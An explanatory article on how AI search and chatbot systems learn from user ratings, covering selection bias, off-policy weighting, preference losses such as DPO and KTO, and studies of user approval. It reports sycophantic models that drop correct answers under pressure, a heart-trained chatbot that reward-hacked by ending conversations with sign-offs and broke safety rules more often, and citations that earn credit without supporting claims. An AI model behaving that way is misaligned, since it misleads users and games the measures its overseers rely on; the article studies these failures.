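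The task becomes harder when a system searches several times and uses each result to decide what to look for next. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) planted an error at a known search, let the system continue, and tested whether diagnostic methods could find it. One method found the error 91% of the time when it was in the first of three searches but never when it was in the second or third, because it nearly always picked the first. Two other methods, a language model judge and one that tries out repairs, found only 25% to 48% of the later errors. These methods had a record of the system's steps, whereas a user who presses thumbs-down usually sees only the final answer.

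A written complaint is much more informative. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) collected complaints from real conversations with chatbots and had language models revise the original answers, with and without seeing the complaint. The larger model resolved the problem in 89% of cases when it saw the complaint and 70% when it did not. For the smaller model, the figures were 53% and 26%.

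"Resolved" here means that another language model judged the revision to have addressed the complaint. Its judgments on these conversations agreed only weakly with those of human reviewers. A revision can also address a complaint that was wrong. Another filter classified only 47.9% of the complaints as applying to everyone asking the same question. The others were personal, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan, and would be poor training data for a system that everybody uses.

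Companies may also underestimate the value of written complaints. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took cases where a revision based on the complaint had resolved the problem and another revision had not, and asked a language model which of the two was better. It chose the successful revision 34% of the time when the larger model had written them, and 54% when the smaller model had. A company that relied on this kind of test could discard useful feedback.

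### Paying users to correct each step

Dai and colleagues' proposal, NExT-Search, would let users correct the intermediate steps. In their example, a user asks the system to plan a trip to an academic conference. The user deletes a search for tourist attractions, adds one for registration fees, and moves the search for the conference dates ahead of the one for flights. The user then removes an outdated page from the results, restricts the sources to the organiser's website, and finally corrects the dates in the answer. After each change, the system repeats the later steps and stores the original and corrected versions as training examples. This would largely solve the blame problem, because each correction is attached to the step it concerns.

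Most people will not want to do this much work, so the proposal includes a simulated user, a software agent that learns a person's preferences from their past behaviour and suggests corrections for them to approve. It might learn that someone likes cheap hotels, but it will not learn from their browsing history when a conference starts. If its suggestions become training data, the search system will learn partly from guesses about its users.

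The third element is payment through a "feedback store", where users would sell their corrections as templates for people with similar searches. They could earn money from purchases, or based on views, downloads or successfully resolved queries. NExT-Search remains an untested proposal.

Payment would bring in more corrections, but many of them could be worthless. If the store paid one cent per view, a gardener who spent an evening on a good template for weedy lawns and got 500 views would earn $5. Someone who used a language model to produce 10,000 templates, each getting ten views before people realised it was useless, would earn $1,000. Paying per download would have a similar effect, since people have to download a template before they can try it.

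Purchases are a better basis because buyers have a reason to be careful, although someone who can recognise a good template may not need to buy one. Paying for resolved queries comes closest to rewarding quality, but the store would have to know when a query is resolved, and Hwang and colleagues' results show how hard that is to infer from behaviour. The store could have specialists check a sample of each seller's templates before paying. That would deter the mass producer, but much of the reliability would then come from the specialists' judgement, which the store would have to pay for.

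### Why propensity correction transfers poorly

Even if users rated answers honestly and the company knew which step to repair, it would have ratings only for answers it had already shown. Ranked search handles a similar problem by dividing clicks by the propensity, which is the probability that the user saw the result. For written answers, the equivalent is the probability that the system would produce that particular answer.

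**Off-policy learning** uses feedback on an old system's output to estimate how well a new system would do, and to improve it, before anyone sees the new system's answers. The standard method gives each rating a weight:

weight = P(new system gives this answer) ÷ P(old system gives this answer)

For example, an old system gives answer A to 900 people, of whom 540 like it, and answer B to 100 people, of whom 80 like it. Overall, 62% are satisfied. A new system would give B nine times out of ten, so each rating of A now counts as one ninth and each rating of B counts as nine. The total is 540 ÷ 9 + 80 × 9 = 780 likes out of 1,000, so an estimated 78% of people would like the new system's answers.

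The calculation becomes unreliable, or has high variance, if the old system rarely gave answer B. If only one person in a thousand saw it, that person's rating counts 900 times. The estimate for the new system is then about 96% if they liked the answer and 6% if they did not. If nobody saw B, the method cannot evaluate it.

Written answers make both problems far worse. A language model with two reasonable choices for each of 100 words could write about 10³⁰ answers, almost none of which anyone has rated. Small changes to the model also compound, because an answer's weight multiplies together how much more or less likely each word has become. If a new model makes each of the 100 words 5% more likely, the answer gets a weight of about 130. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) explains that, in general, when there are very many options, the old system covers only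 a small fraction of them, and the estimates for the rest are poor.

The system in *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues, 2025) chooses among a fixed set of prompts (instructions to a language model), so it does not have to consider every possible text. It also shares feedback between similar sentences. If users like one description of a film, that counts as partial evidence that they would like similar ones.

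In a simulation with 1,000 options, the method did better with 500 ratings than the alternatives did with 8,000. In a second experiment, where a language model wrote personalised film descriptions, the method's average improvement was about five times that of the other methods. The ratings came from a model trained on a film-rating dataset, so the experiments do not show how real users would respond.

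Sharing feedback between similar sentences makes sense for film descriptions, because a slight rewording rarely changes whether people like them. It is riskier for facts. "Keep the child awake" and "there is no need to keep the child awake" share most of their words, and a method that treats them as similar would count approval of one in favour of the other. Kiyohara and colleagues' analysis shows that their method becomes less accurate when it groups together sentences that deserve different ratings.

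### Who gives feedback

We have assumed so far that people who rate answers are typical of those who don't, but very few people give ratings. The Allen Institute for AI's Asta tool answers scientific questions with cited reports. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) found that fewer than 2% of these reports received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They used clicks on papers as their main measure of success instead, because clicks better predicted whether users would return. Clicks are therefore a good guide to engagement, but they don't show whether the reports were correct.

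Users sometimes give no feedback because the interface is poorly designed. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) identified four barriers to good feedback on conversational systems, including the difficulty of verifying what the system says. People gave better feedback when the interface helped them overcome these barriers.

Users who do respond are often the most dissatisfied. This bias is hard to correct because the same ratings can fit different satisfaction rates equally well, as *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) shows. If 1,000 answers receive 20 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down, and all users are equally likely to respond, then 40% of the answers were satisfactory. But if 2.5% of satisfied users and 15% of dissatisfied ones respond, the same ratings mean that 80% were satisfactory.

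The researchers tested several corrections on about 10,000 answers that GPT-4 had scored, 62.5% of which counted as good. They simulated users who were up to ten times as likely to rate a bad answer as a good one. The average of the simulated ratings put the share of good answers at only 26%. Weighting the ratings by how often people responded on each topic, which is equivalent to propensity correction, raised this to 38%. A more elaborate model, which started from the assumption that dissatisfied users respond about two and a half times as often as satisfied ones, gave 55%, with a plausible range of 38% to 72%.

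The assumption helps only when it is roughly right. When the simulated users' response rates depended on the topic alone, the simple weighting was almost exact, while the elaborate model was off by 12.5 points. A company would have to ask a random sample of the users who pressed neither feedback button to learn how many of them were satisfied. Morandi and Viswanathan argue that companies can get the information they need from their existing feedback statistics, but those statistics show only how many people pressed each button.

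## Whether users' ratings track reliability

Even ratings from every user would tell a company only what people thought of its answers. Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation between users' ratings and automatic scores for citation support, but most of their ratings came from a single search company. Researchers can examine what people respond to more closely in a larger public collection of judgements on AI search.

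### Votes on AI search answers

For *Search Arena* (2025), Miroyan, Wu and colleagues set up a public website where anyone could ask two anonymous AI search systems a question and vote for the better answer. Between 18 March and 8 May 2025, they collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models, from 11,650 people in 136 countries. Only 19.3% of the prompts asked for a simple fact. Most of the others asked for things like a recommendation, an analysis or a summary of several sources, which often have no single correct answer.

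To find out what winning answers had in common, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning the results of paired contests into scores. It gives each AI system a strength, and the difference between two strengths determines the odds that one system beats the other. The researchers then added differences between the answers themselves, such as their length:

log odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + β × (scaled difference in a feature)

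If β is zero, the feature has no effect on an answer's odds of winning. Otherwise, each additional unit of the feature multiplies those odds by e^β. A unit is a step on a normalised scale, not an extra word or link. The last column below shows the effect of a one-unit advantage on an answer that would otherwise have an even chance of winning.

| Feature of the answer | β | Odds multiplied by | Chance of winning |
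|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 1.40 | 58% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 1.23 | 55% |
| Citations that support their claim | 0.285 | 1.33 | 57% |
| Citations irrelevant to their claim | 0.273 | 1.31 | 57% |
| Citing technology sites such as Stack Overflow | 0.073 | 1.08 | 52% |
| Citing Wikipedia | −0.071 | 0.93 | 48% |

Some of these preferences are sensible. The effect of length was less than half as large for factual questions, so people seem to want short answers to simple questions. Citing blogs and social media helped slightly, while citing Wikipedia hurt slightly. The researchers read some of the losing answers and found that the Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or too old for a question about the news. Voters could reasonably object to that without considering Wikipedia inaccurate.

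The two middle rows are harder to defend. The researchers had a language model split answers into claims and compare each claim with the page cited for it. Supporting and irrelevant citations were almost equally associated with winning. Citations that contradicted their claim had no significant effect, although the sample may have had too few of them to detect one.

Developers commonly train reward models with the same Bradley-Terry formula, so a reward model fitted to these votes would credit irrelevant citations nearly as much as supporting ones. Suppose a system has written that early autumn is the best time to spray a weedy lawn, but has found no page that says so. It could search again for a source, or it could link to a gardening site's page about mowing, which would take less work and earn nearly the same credit. Training would not teach the system to avoid good citations, since those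 also raise the score, but it would give the system very little reason to prefer them.

Miroyan and colleagues stress that their analysis is correlational. Irrelevant citations may simply be common in answers that people liked for other reasons. The figures on citation support come from only about 800 conversations. Visitors to such a website may differ from ordinary searchers, and outsiders can manipulate votes of this kind.

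The researchers also asked three experts to judge 100 of the contests. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the original voters 68% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The votes are therefore not random, but the experts often preferred the other answer. Some of that disagreement is legitimate, because only the person who asked the question knows exactly what they wanted.

### Citation accuracy and perceived usefulness

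An early audit suggested that people preferred answers with inaccurate citations. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) tested Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat on 1,450 queries in early 2023 and had 34 people assess the answers. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to, a measure called citation precision. The correlation between an engine's citation precision and how useful people found its answers was −0.96.

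This correlation is strong, but it is based on only four engines. With four data points, two unrelated measures would produce a correlation at least this strong about one time in 25. It also compares engines rather than individual answers, so it cannot show that people preferred the worse-cited of two answers from the same engine.

Liu and colleagues suggest that copying explains the result. Some engines copied or closely paraphrased their sources, which made the citations accurate but often added sentences that had little to do with the question. If that explanation is right, people gave those answers lower ratings because the text was irrelevant, not because they preferred inaccurate citations. Together with the votes in *Search Arena* and Wang and colleagues' results, the evidence suggests that perceived usefulness and citation accuracy are nearly unrelated rather than inversely related.

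The 2026 audits by Agnoli and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues show that AI search answers still contain unsupported statements, although the methods differ too much to establish a trend. Reliability also depends on the subject. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article about AI tools in general, cites a study in which ChatGPT invented only 0.6% of its academic references on scientific topics with a broad consensus.

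Checking the links would only partly help users. Accuracy and citation support were almost unrelated in Agnoli and colleagues' sample, so an answer could be inaccurate even if a user found support for every sentence in the linked sources.

### How citations and warnings affect trust

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) used an experiment to test whether citations themselves change people's opinions of an answer. They showed 4,927 US adults the answers that Google's AI had given to nine queries, on subjects such as inflation, gun control and adult vaccines. Randomly chosen groups saw the same text with different additions. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was on a seven-point scale, and the researchers averaged the five ratings into a measure of trust.

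Adding links to sources raised trust by 0.091 points. For seven of the queries, the researchers prepared a version in which one link was broken or led to an irrelevant page. Trust in those answers was 0.021 points lower, but not significantly so. Participants paid some attention to the links, since they spent about six seconds longer on each answer that had them. But people whose first answer contained a bad link trusted that answer no less than others did.

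Adding links had a real but very small benefit. The test of bad links was also mild, because the researchers changed one link and left the text alone, so someone who judged the text on its merits had no reason to lower their rating. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* describes a tougher test, in which people saw a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations increased trust even when they were random.

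Li and Aral also tested how openness about uncertainty, which is part of reliability, affects trust. One group saw some claims highlighted in orange, meaning that Google had found conflicting information or nothing relevant. Some versions also used green to highlight claims that other pages supported. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.157 points on average. Answers with only orange highlighting scored 0.338 points lower than answers with both colours, so the warnings probably caused most of the drop.

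Participants were right to be more cautious about a claim that other pages contradict. But if a company uses their ratings to choose between two designs, the one that shows where its answers are weak will look worse. This may not happen with every design. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) found that colour-coded highlighting helped people spot errors and make more accurate decisions without affecting the other outcomes measured.

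The same researchers compared AI search with traditional search and found that people using AI search finished their tasks faster and reported a more satisfying experience. Their decisions were about as accurate as those of people using traditional search when the AI was right, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* relays a similar finding from researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School that people accepted incorrect AI answers 80% of the time and were more confident than those working without AI. People who confidently accept a wrong answer are unlikely to give it a thumbs-down.

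People's opinions of an answer also depend on what others seem to think of it. In another part of their experiment, Li and Aral displayed a randomly generated percentage of users who had supposedly found the information helpful. Percentages between 5 and 35 lowered trust by 0.213 points compared with percentages between 65 and 95, which is more than twice the effect of adding citations. If a search company displayed ratings next to its answers, earlier ratings would influence later ones.

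### How people rate answers that agree with them

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering users in ways that make answers less accurate. It matters for AI search because users can now argue with an answer, and because a query often reveals what the person hopes to hear. OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o in 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, created four versions of GPT-5.4-mini by varying its instructions. One put accuracy ahead of agreement, two were sycophantic to different degrees, and the fourth had no special instructions. They then asked each version factual questions and repeatedly pressed it to accept a wrong answer. Separately, 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of the versions and rated it on a five-point scale.

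| Version | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% |

People rated the most accurate version 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust on average, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary model, which had no special instructions. They also found the most accurate version less respectful than any other. Ratings for the two sycophantic versions did not differ significantly from those for the ordinary model, even though the strongly sycophantic one gave up nearly all its correct answers under pressure.

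This does not mean that people knowingly chose wrong answers, because the factual test was separate from the conversations and the policy questions had no correct answer. The instructions may have changed the model's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so the low ratings could reflect a brusque manner. In that case, the developer could soften the wording without losing accuracy.

For one experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or did not. Those with the sycophantic chatbot rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. They also came away more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends. Participants described the sycophantic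 chatbot as objective or fair about as often as they did the other one, so many had not recognised the flattery.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the appeal of sycophancy, because Cheng and colleagues had instructed the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". A chatbot that weighed both sides might have scored better. The paper's final version, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), covers three experiments with 2,405 participants.

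In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say that it had understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it had given the most useful advice. This suggests that people can separate the two qualities when asked about each, a difference that a single thumbs-up button cannot record.

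In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants compared written responses to personal and workplace conflicts, ranging from critical to extremely flattering. They rated neutral or supportive responses higher than critical ones, but ratings fell when responses were openly sycophantic. In most conditions, participants also found the most flattering responses less warm. Users may therefore rate crude flattery poorly but still favour milder flattery, which is harder to tell from a good answer that happens to be supportive.

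### Approval of potentially harmful conversations

Evidence from a deployed product shows a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would leave someone with false beliefs or lead them to hand over a moral judgement or personal decision to the AI. For example, a chatbot might confirm a user's unfounded suspicion that people are following them.

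In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, fewer than one in a thousand carried a severe risk of false beliefs. To study approval, the researchers used a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. This pattern held for all three kinds of risk and was consistent across subjects.

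The researchers then looked for signs that the harm had happened. Approval was still above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted against their own values or accepted a judgement that was not really theirs. Some users in the second group had sent a partner or relative a message drafted by the AI, then returned to say they regretted it. The low approval in this group is partly a result of the definition, because the researchers often identified such cases by the user's regret. The pattern still fits the explanation that people lower their ratings when they discover a problem, which users who still hold a false belief have not done.

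The analysis has several weaknesses. Users who give ratings are not typical, and each rating applied to a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a better answer. The language models that classified the conversations also made mistakes. Most of the risky conversations concerned personal matters, so the results apply more directly to questions about a relationship or an illness than to questions about train times.

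Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would favour disempowering answers, as users' thumbs ratings did. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited harmful answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 generate 32 responses to each. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers then selected the best response. This barely changed the share of disempowering answers, so the reward model had not simply copied the bias in the thumbs data, but it did not correct it either.

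### What users are well placed to judge

Users have an advantage over any expert because they know what they meant. Someone who asks "how to get rid of moss" because their roof is mossy can tell at once that advice about lawns is useless to them, while an expert who sees only the question might give that advice the top score. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that language models had a similar weakness, often failing to prefer the revision that resolved a user's complaint.

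Users can also notice when an answer lacks information. Miroyan and colleagues compared AI search systems with a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that could not search the web. In 315 matchups, voters preferred the system with search 126 times and the one without it 90 times, with 99 ties. The gap was widest on factual questions.

Another test largely rules out the possibility that citations gave the search systems an unfair advantage. On a general chatbot website, the researchers compared Gemini with and without search and hid the citations. Voters showed no significant preference over all 544 contests, but on factual questions they preferred the version with search, so they must have been responding to something in the text. The researchers point to its precise figures, dates and names. Those details are more likely to be right when a system has looked them up, but a voter who likes the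 precision may not know whether they are correct.

People can judge an answer better when they can test it themselves. A programmer can run the code, a cook can taste the sauce, and someone who asks for a museum's opening hours will find out on arrival whether they were right. Their ratings can reflect the result if they try the answer before rating it or are willing to come back afterwards.

### Which errors ratings can detect

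Whether an error affects the ratings depends mainly on what the user knows when they rate the answer. The table is a rough guide based on the evidence so far; no study has measured all these errors together.

| Error | What the user needs in order to notice it | Effect on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Answering the wrong question | Their own intention | Usually lowers them |
| Obviously missing or outdated facts | Some familiarity with the subject | Often lowers them |
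| Instructions that fail when tried | A chance to try them before rating | Lowers them if the user comes back |
| A broken or irrelevant citation | Opening the link and reading the page | Little or none |
| A plausible false claim | Independent knowledge | Little or none |
| A missing warning | Knowing that the warning exists | Little or none |
| Wrongly agreeing with the user | Doubting a welcome answer | May raise them |

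The lower half of the table includes some of the most common errors, such as the missing content in Agnoli and colleagues' health overviews. The liver patient cannot complain that an answer lacks a warning they have never heard of, and they like the answer more without it.

Collecting more ratings would not solve this, because a large sample tends to cancel out only the mistakes that differ from person to person. When nearly everyone lacks the same piece of knowledge, a million ratings contain the same error as a thousand, and the larger sample only gives a more precise measure of how much people liked the answer.

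Asking users for feedback later would help with some errors. A gardener who gave a recipe for homemade weed spray a thumbs-up for its clear instructions could report the dead grass three weeks later.

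## Training answer models on user feedback

To train a model on its users' ratings, despite their blind spots, a company first has to express them as a number that training can raise or lower. A number that training lowers is called a loss. The choice of loss determines which ratings the model learns from and how strongly each one affects it.

### Predicting a thumbs-up

The simplest reward model is a classifier that reads a question x and an answer y and estimates p, the probability that the user would press the thumbs-up. For each past rating, t is 1 if the user pressed the thumbs-up and 0 if they pressed the thumbs-down. Training lowers the average of

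loss = −[t × log p + (1 − t) × log(1 − p)]

Only one of the two terms is nonzero for any given rating. If the classifier gave a 0.9 probability that the user would like the answer, and the user did, the loss is −log 0.9, or about 0.1. If the user disliked it, the loss is −log 0.1, or about 2.3. Confident mistakes produce a large loss, so the average loss is lowest when the classifier's estimates match how often people approve. If 80% of raters like an overview of liver tests that lacks the warning about normal results, a perfect classifier gives it 0.8.

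When users choose between two answers, developers usually train the reward model on the pair. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, give the standard loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋))

Here r is the reward model's score, y₊ is the answer the user preferred and y₋ is the one they rejected. The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z) converts the difference in scores into a probability. This is the Bradley-Terry model that *Search Arena* uses to analyze votes. Because only the difference matters, the scores show which answer people liked better but not whether they liked either.

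Companies have far more ratings of single answers than paired comparisons, and they lose little accuracy by training on the single ratings. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) took a public set of paired judgements, randomly kept one answer from each pair and trained a classifier on those single answers. The classifier was only 3% less accurate at picking the better of two answers than a model trained on the full pairs.

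### Reinforcement learning against the score

In the next stage, training adjusts the language model to raise

average r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

In this formula, π is the model in training, and π(y|x) is the probability that it gives answer y to question x. π₀ is the same model before this stage began. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much π differs from π₀. It is the average of log[π(y|x) ÷ π₀(y|x)] over the answers that π writes. β sets how strongly the formula penalizes this difference. Without this penalty, a model could raise its score while getting worse in other ways, such as writing less grammatical text.

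The most popular algorithm for this stage, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also limits how much each update can change the model. Ai and colleagues explain that it does this because one overly large update can ruin the model's performance.

If training succeeds completely, the final model π* has a simple form:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) ÷ β) ÷ Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Under this formula, training can magnify a mild preference. Suppose a model answers the liver question in two ways equally often, with the warning and without it. Users slightly prefer the reassuring version, so the reward model gives it 1.2 and the version with the warning 1.0. If β is 1, the trained model leaves out the warning 55% of the time. With the same user preferences but a β of 0.1, the model leaves out the warning 88% of the time.

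### Tuning directly on pairs

Reinforcement learning is slow, since the model has to keep writing new answers, and it is often unstable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids it. Rearranging the formula for π* gives the reward in terms of the model itself:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) ÷ π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the question, so it cancels out when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. Putting the rest into the loss for pairs gives

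loss = −log σ(β log[π(y₊|x) ÷ π₀(y₊|x)] − β log[π(y₋|x) ÷ π₀(y₋|x)])

The symbols mean the same as before. Training lowers this loss by making the preferred answer more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was at the start. The method needs no separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it and reports that it matched or outperformed existing reinforcement learning methods with almost no adjustment of settings. The paper leaves open how over-optimisation, which means pursuing a reward past the point where doing so improves the answers, would appear with this method.

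### Tuning on single ratings

DPO suits Google's side-by-side test in AI Mode, where one person compares two answers to the same question. A thumbs-up under an AI Overview has no second answer to go with it. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues developed for such ratings, borrows from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's finding that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The loss for each rating is

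thumbs-up: λ₊ × [1 − σ(β(r − z))]

thumbs-down: λ₋ × [1 − σ(β(z − r))]

where r is now log[π(y|x) ÷ π₀(y|x)], or how much more likely training has made the rated answer. The reference point z is the KL divergence between the new model and the old one, which in practice the method only estimates. A liked answer has to gain more than z to count as a gain, so the model makes no progress by changing in a crude way that raises z as well. Here β controls how soon further change stops paying off, and λ₊ and λ₋ are the weights on the two kinds of rating.

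The weights matter because thumbs-up and thumbs-down rarely arrive in equal numbers. For a system with 1,000 thumbs-up and 10,000 thumbs-down, Ethayarajh and colleagues' rule of thumb gives each thumbs-up 10 to 15 times the weight of a thumbs-down. This compensates for the unequal counts, but not for differences in who gives ratings.

Single ratings seem to be technically enough to train a model. On a test of school maths problems, a model tuned with KTO scored 53.5%, while one tuned with DPO on the same data scored 40.0%. KTO still reached 50.0% when trained on only one answer from each pair. But the ratings in that experiment came from an AI system, so the result does not show that users' ratings contain information about what is correct.

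KTO also tolerates some noise, because a rating has almost no effect on the model when r is very far from z in either direction. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that this can protect a model from mislabelled examples, such as an accidental thumbs-up, but can also prevent it from learning from difficult examples that it needs. For instance, once a model strongly favours the liver answer without the warning, a specialist's thumbs-down on that answer could have little effect.

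Users also contradict one another. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that when most people prefer one answer and a minority prefer another, DPO can in some cases produce the minority's choice more often, whereas a KTO update with equal weights moves towards the majority's. Following the majority is a sensible default for questions of taste, but it is less helpful when the minority are the users who checked whether the answer was correct.

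### Early systems that learned from their users

Some of the first evidence comes from systems simpler than today's AI search. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Continually Improving Extractive QA via Human Feedback*, deployed a system that answers a question by copying a phrase from a passage. People asked it things they wanted to know and gave feedback on its answers, and the researchers used that feedback to improve the next version. The system got better over thousands of interactions, and feedback also showed promise for adapting it to new subjects. It may have helped that a copied phrase is easier to check than an essay drawn from ten web pages.

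Meta came closer to AI search with *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (Xu, Ung and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers talked to chatbots, most of which could search the internet, and said whether each reply was satisfactory. If it wasn't, they said what the chatbot should have done better. They could also write a better search query, pick out the relevant part of the search results or write a better reply. The chatbot then continued from the corrected step. The researchers collected more than 14,000 conversations this way.

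In the first round, crowdworkers found no fault with 52.5% of the chatbots' replies. They traced 28% of the faulty replies to the search query, 37% to poor use of the results and 35% to something else. After the researchers retrained the chatbots on this feedback and redeployed them, the share of good replies rose to 56.4%. The comparison is rough because the second round mixed several training methods.

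Corrections to a particular step improved the chatbots more than feedback on the final reply did, and combining these corrections with good-or-bad ratings worked best. This somewhat supports Dai and colleagues' proposal to let search users correct each step, although the corrections here came from crowdworkers who had agreed to make them.

Meta used data from this project to train BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with internet access, a long-term memory and about 65 times as many parameters as BlenderBot 2. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that human evaluators rated it above earlier chatbots, including its predecessors. Meta opened the chatbot to the public and planned to keep training it on users' conversations. The improvement at launch came before any learning from the public, and was presumably due in part to the model's size.

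### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

By 2025, Meta was training on the reactions of ordinary users. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction, and they do so for about 0.1% of messages. Han and colleagues chose this signal partly because it was associated with people coming back. If the share of messages that a new user hearted on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs-up, the figure was 5%.

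The researchers trained a classifier on one million examples, each containing a reply and up to ten turns of the conversation. A random sample of that size would have included only about 1,000 replies with a heart reaction, so they added more until 100,000 had one. They treated all replies without a heart as negative examples, even though most people who like a message don't react to it.

The classifier was very good at predicting which versions of the chatbot would get more hearts. The researchers took ten versions, none of them trained to attract hearts, and compared the classifier's average score for each on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts with the change in hearts during live tests. The correlation across versions was 0.95, though predicting how a whole version will do is much easier than predicting one person's reaction to one reply.

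They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. They repeatedly had the model generate four replies to a prompt, then trained it towards the reply with the highest score. The score gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three versions, while the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Two other reward models, based on judgements by expert annotators, scored helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts in a live A/B test.

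| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million prompts, approximately | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is well beyond chance. The 9.7% gain is less certain, with a plausible range from about 1% to 19%. Han and colleagues write that the new models kept their helpfulness and safety, but the helpfulness score of the version with the most hearts fell by 16%, and both heart-trained versions broke safety rules more often than the original.

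The row about "bye" shows an unintended effect of this training. People often put a heart on the last message of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The classifier learned this association, and the language model learned to say goodbye. At the highest weight, it sometimes ended conversations for no reason and repeated sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Researchers call this **reward hacking**, which means that a model raises its measured reward without achieving what the reward was supposed to measure.

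Han and colleagues limited the problem by keeping the weight low. They suggest it would be better to reward predicted hearts only when a reply also scores highly for helpfulness. A reply that says goodbye to someone who has just asked a question would then get no reward for predicted hearts.

The experiment measured how much people liked a general chatbot, not whether AI search answers became more accurate. There is good reason to doubt that they would have. Users gave hearts to factual answers they believed were correct, but the classifier was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones, and the researchers expected it to improve only tone and style. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The classifier also tended to give justified refusals low scores, because people rarely give hearts to refusals.

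### Learning from what users type next

A user who never presses a button may still type "that's the wrong year". Such messages are much more common than hearts.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for feedback in two public collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS and WildChat. They labelled 109 conversations by hand and found that in longer ones, more than half of the later messages contained feedback, most of it negative. They counted direct complaints, reworded requests and demands for more detail as negative feedback.

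The simplest way to use these messages is to treat answers that users praised as good examples and answers they complained about as bad ones. Liu and colleagues did this with KTO, and the results depended on the model. On WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, Vicuna-7B's score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 when it was trained on the LMSYS feedback, and to 24.3 when it was trained on the WildChat feedback instead. Its score on an easier test hardly changed. Mistral-7B, which started much lower, improved on the easier test, but it improved on WildBench only with the WildChat feedback.

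They also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the criticised answers, either using the complaint or from the original question alone, and trained the smaller models on the rewritten answers. With the WildChat data, Vicuna scored higher on the easier test when GPT-4o-mini had seen the complaints (6.86 versus 6.38), but lower on WildBench (23.4 versus 28.0). This may be because WildBench requests are already precise, and a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

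In the LMSYS conversations, many users who praised the chatbot were trying to get it to break its safety rules and encouraged it when it did. A training method that treats all praise as a sign of quality would reinforce the rule-breaking.

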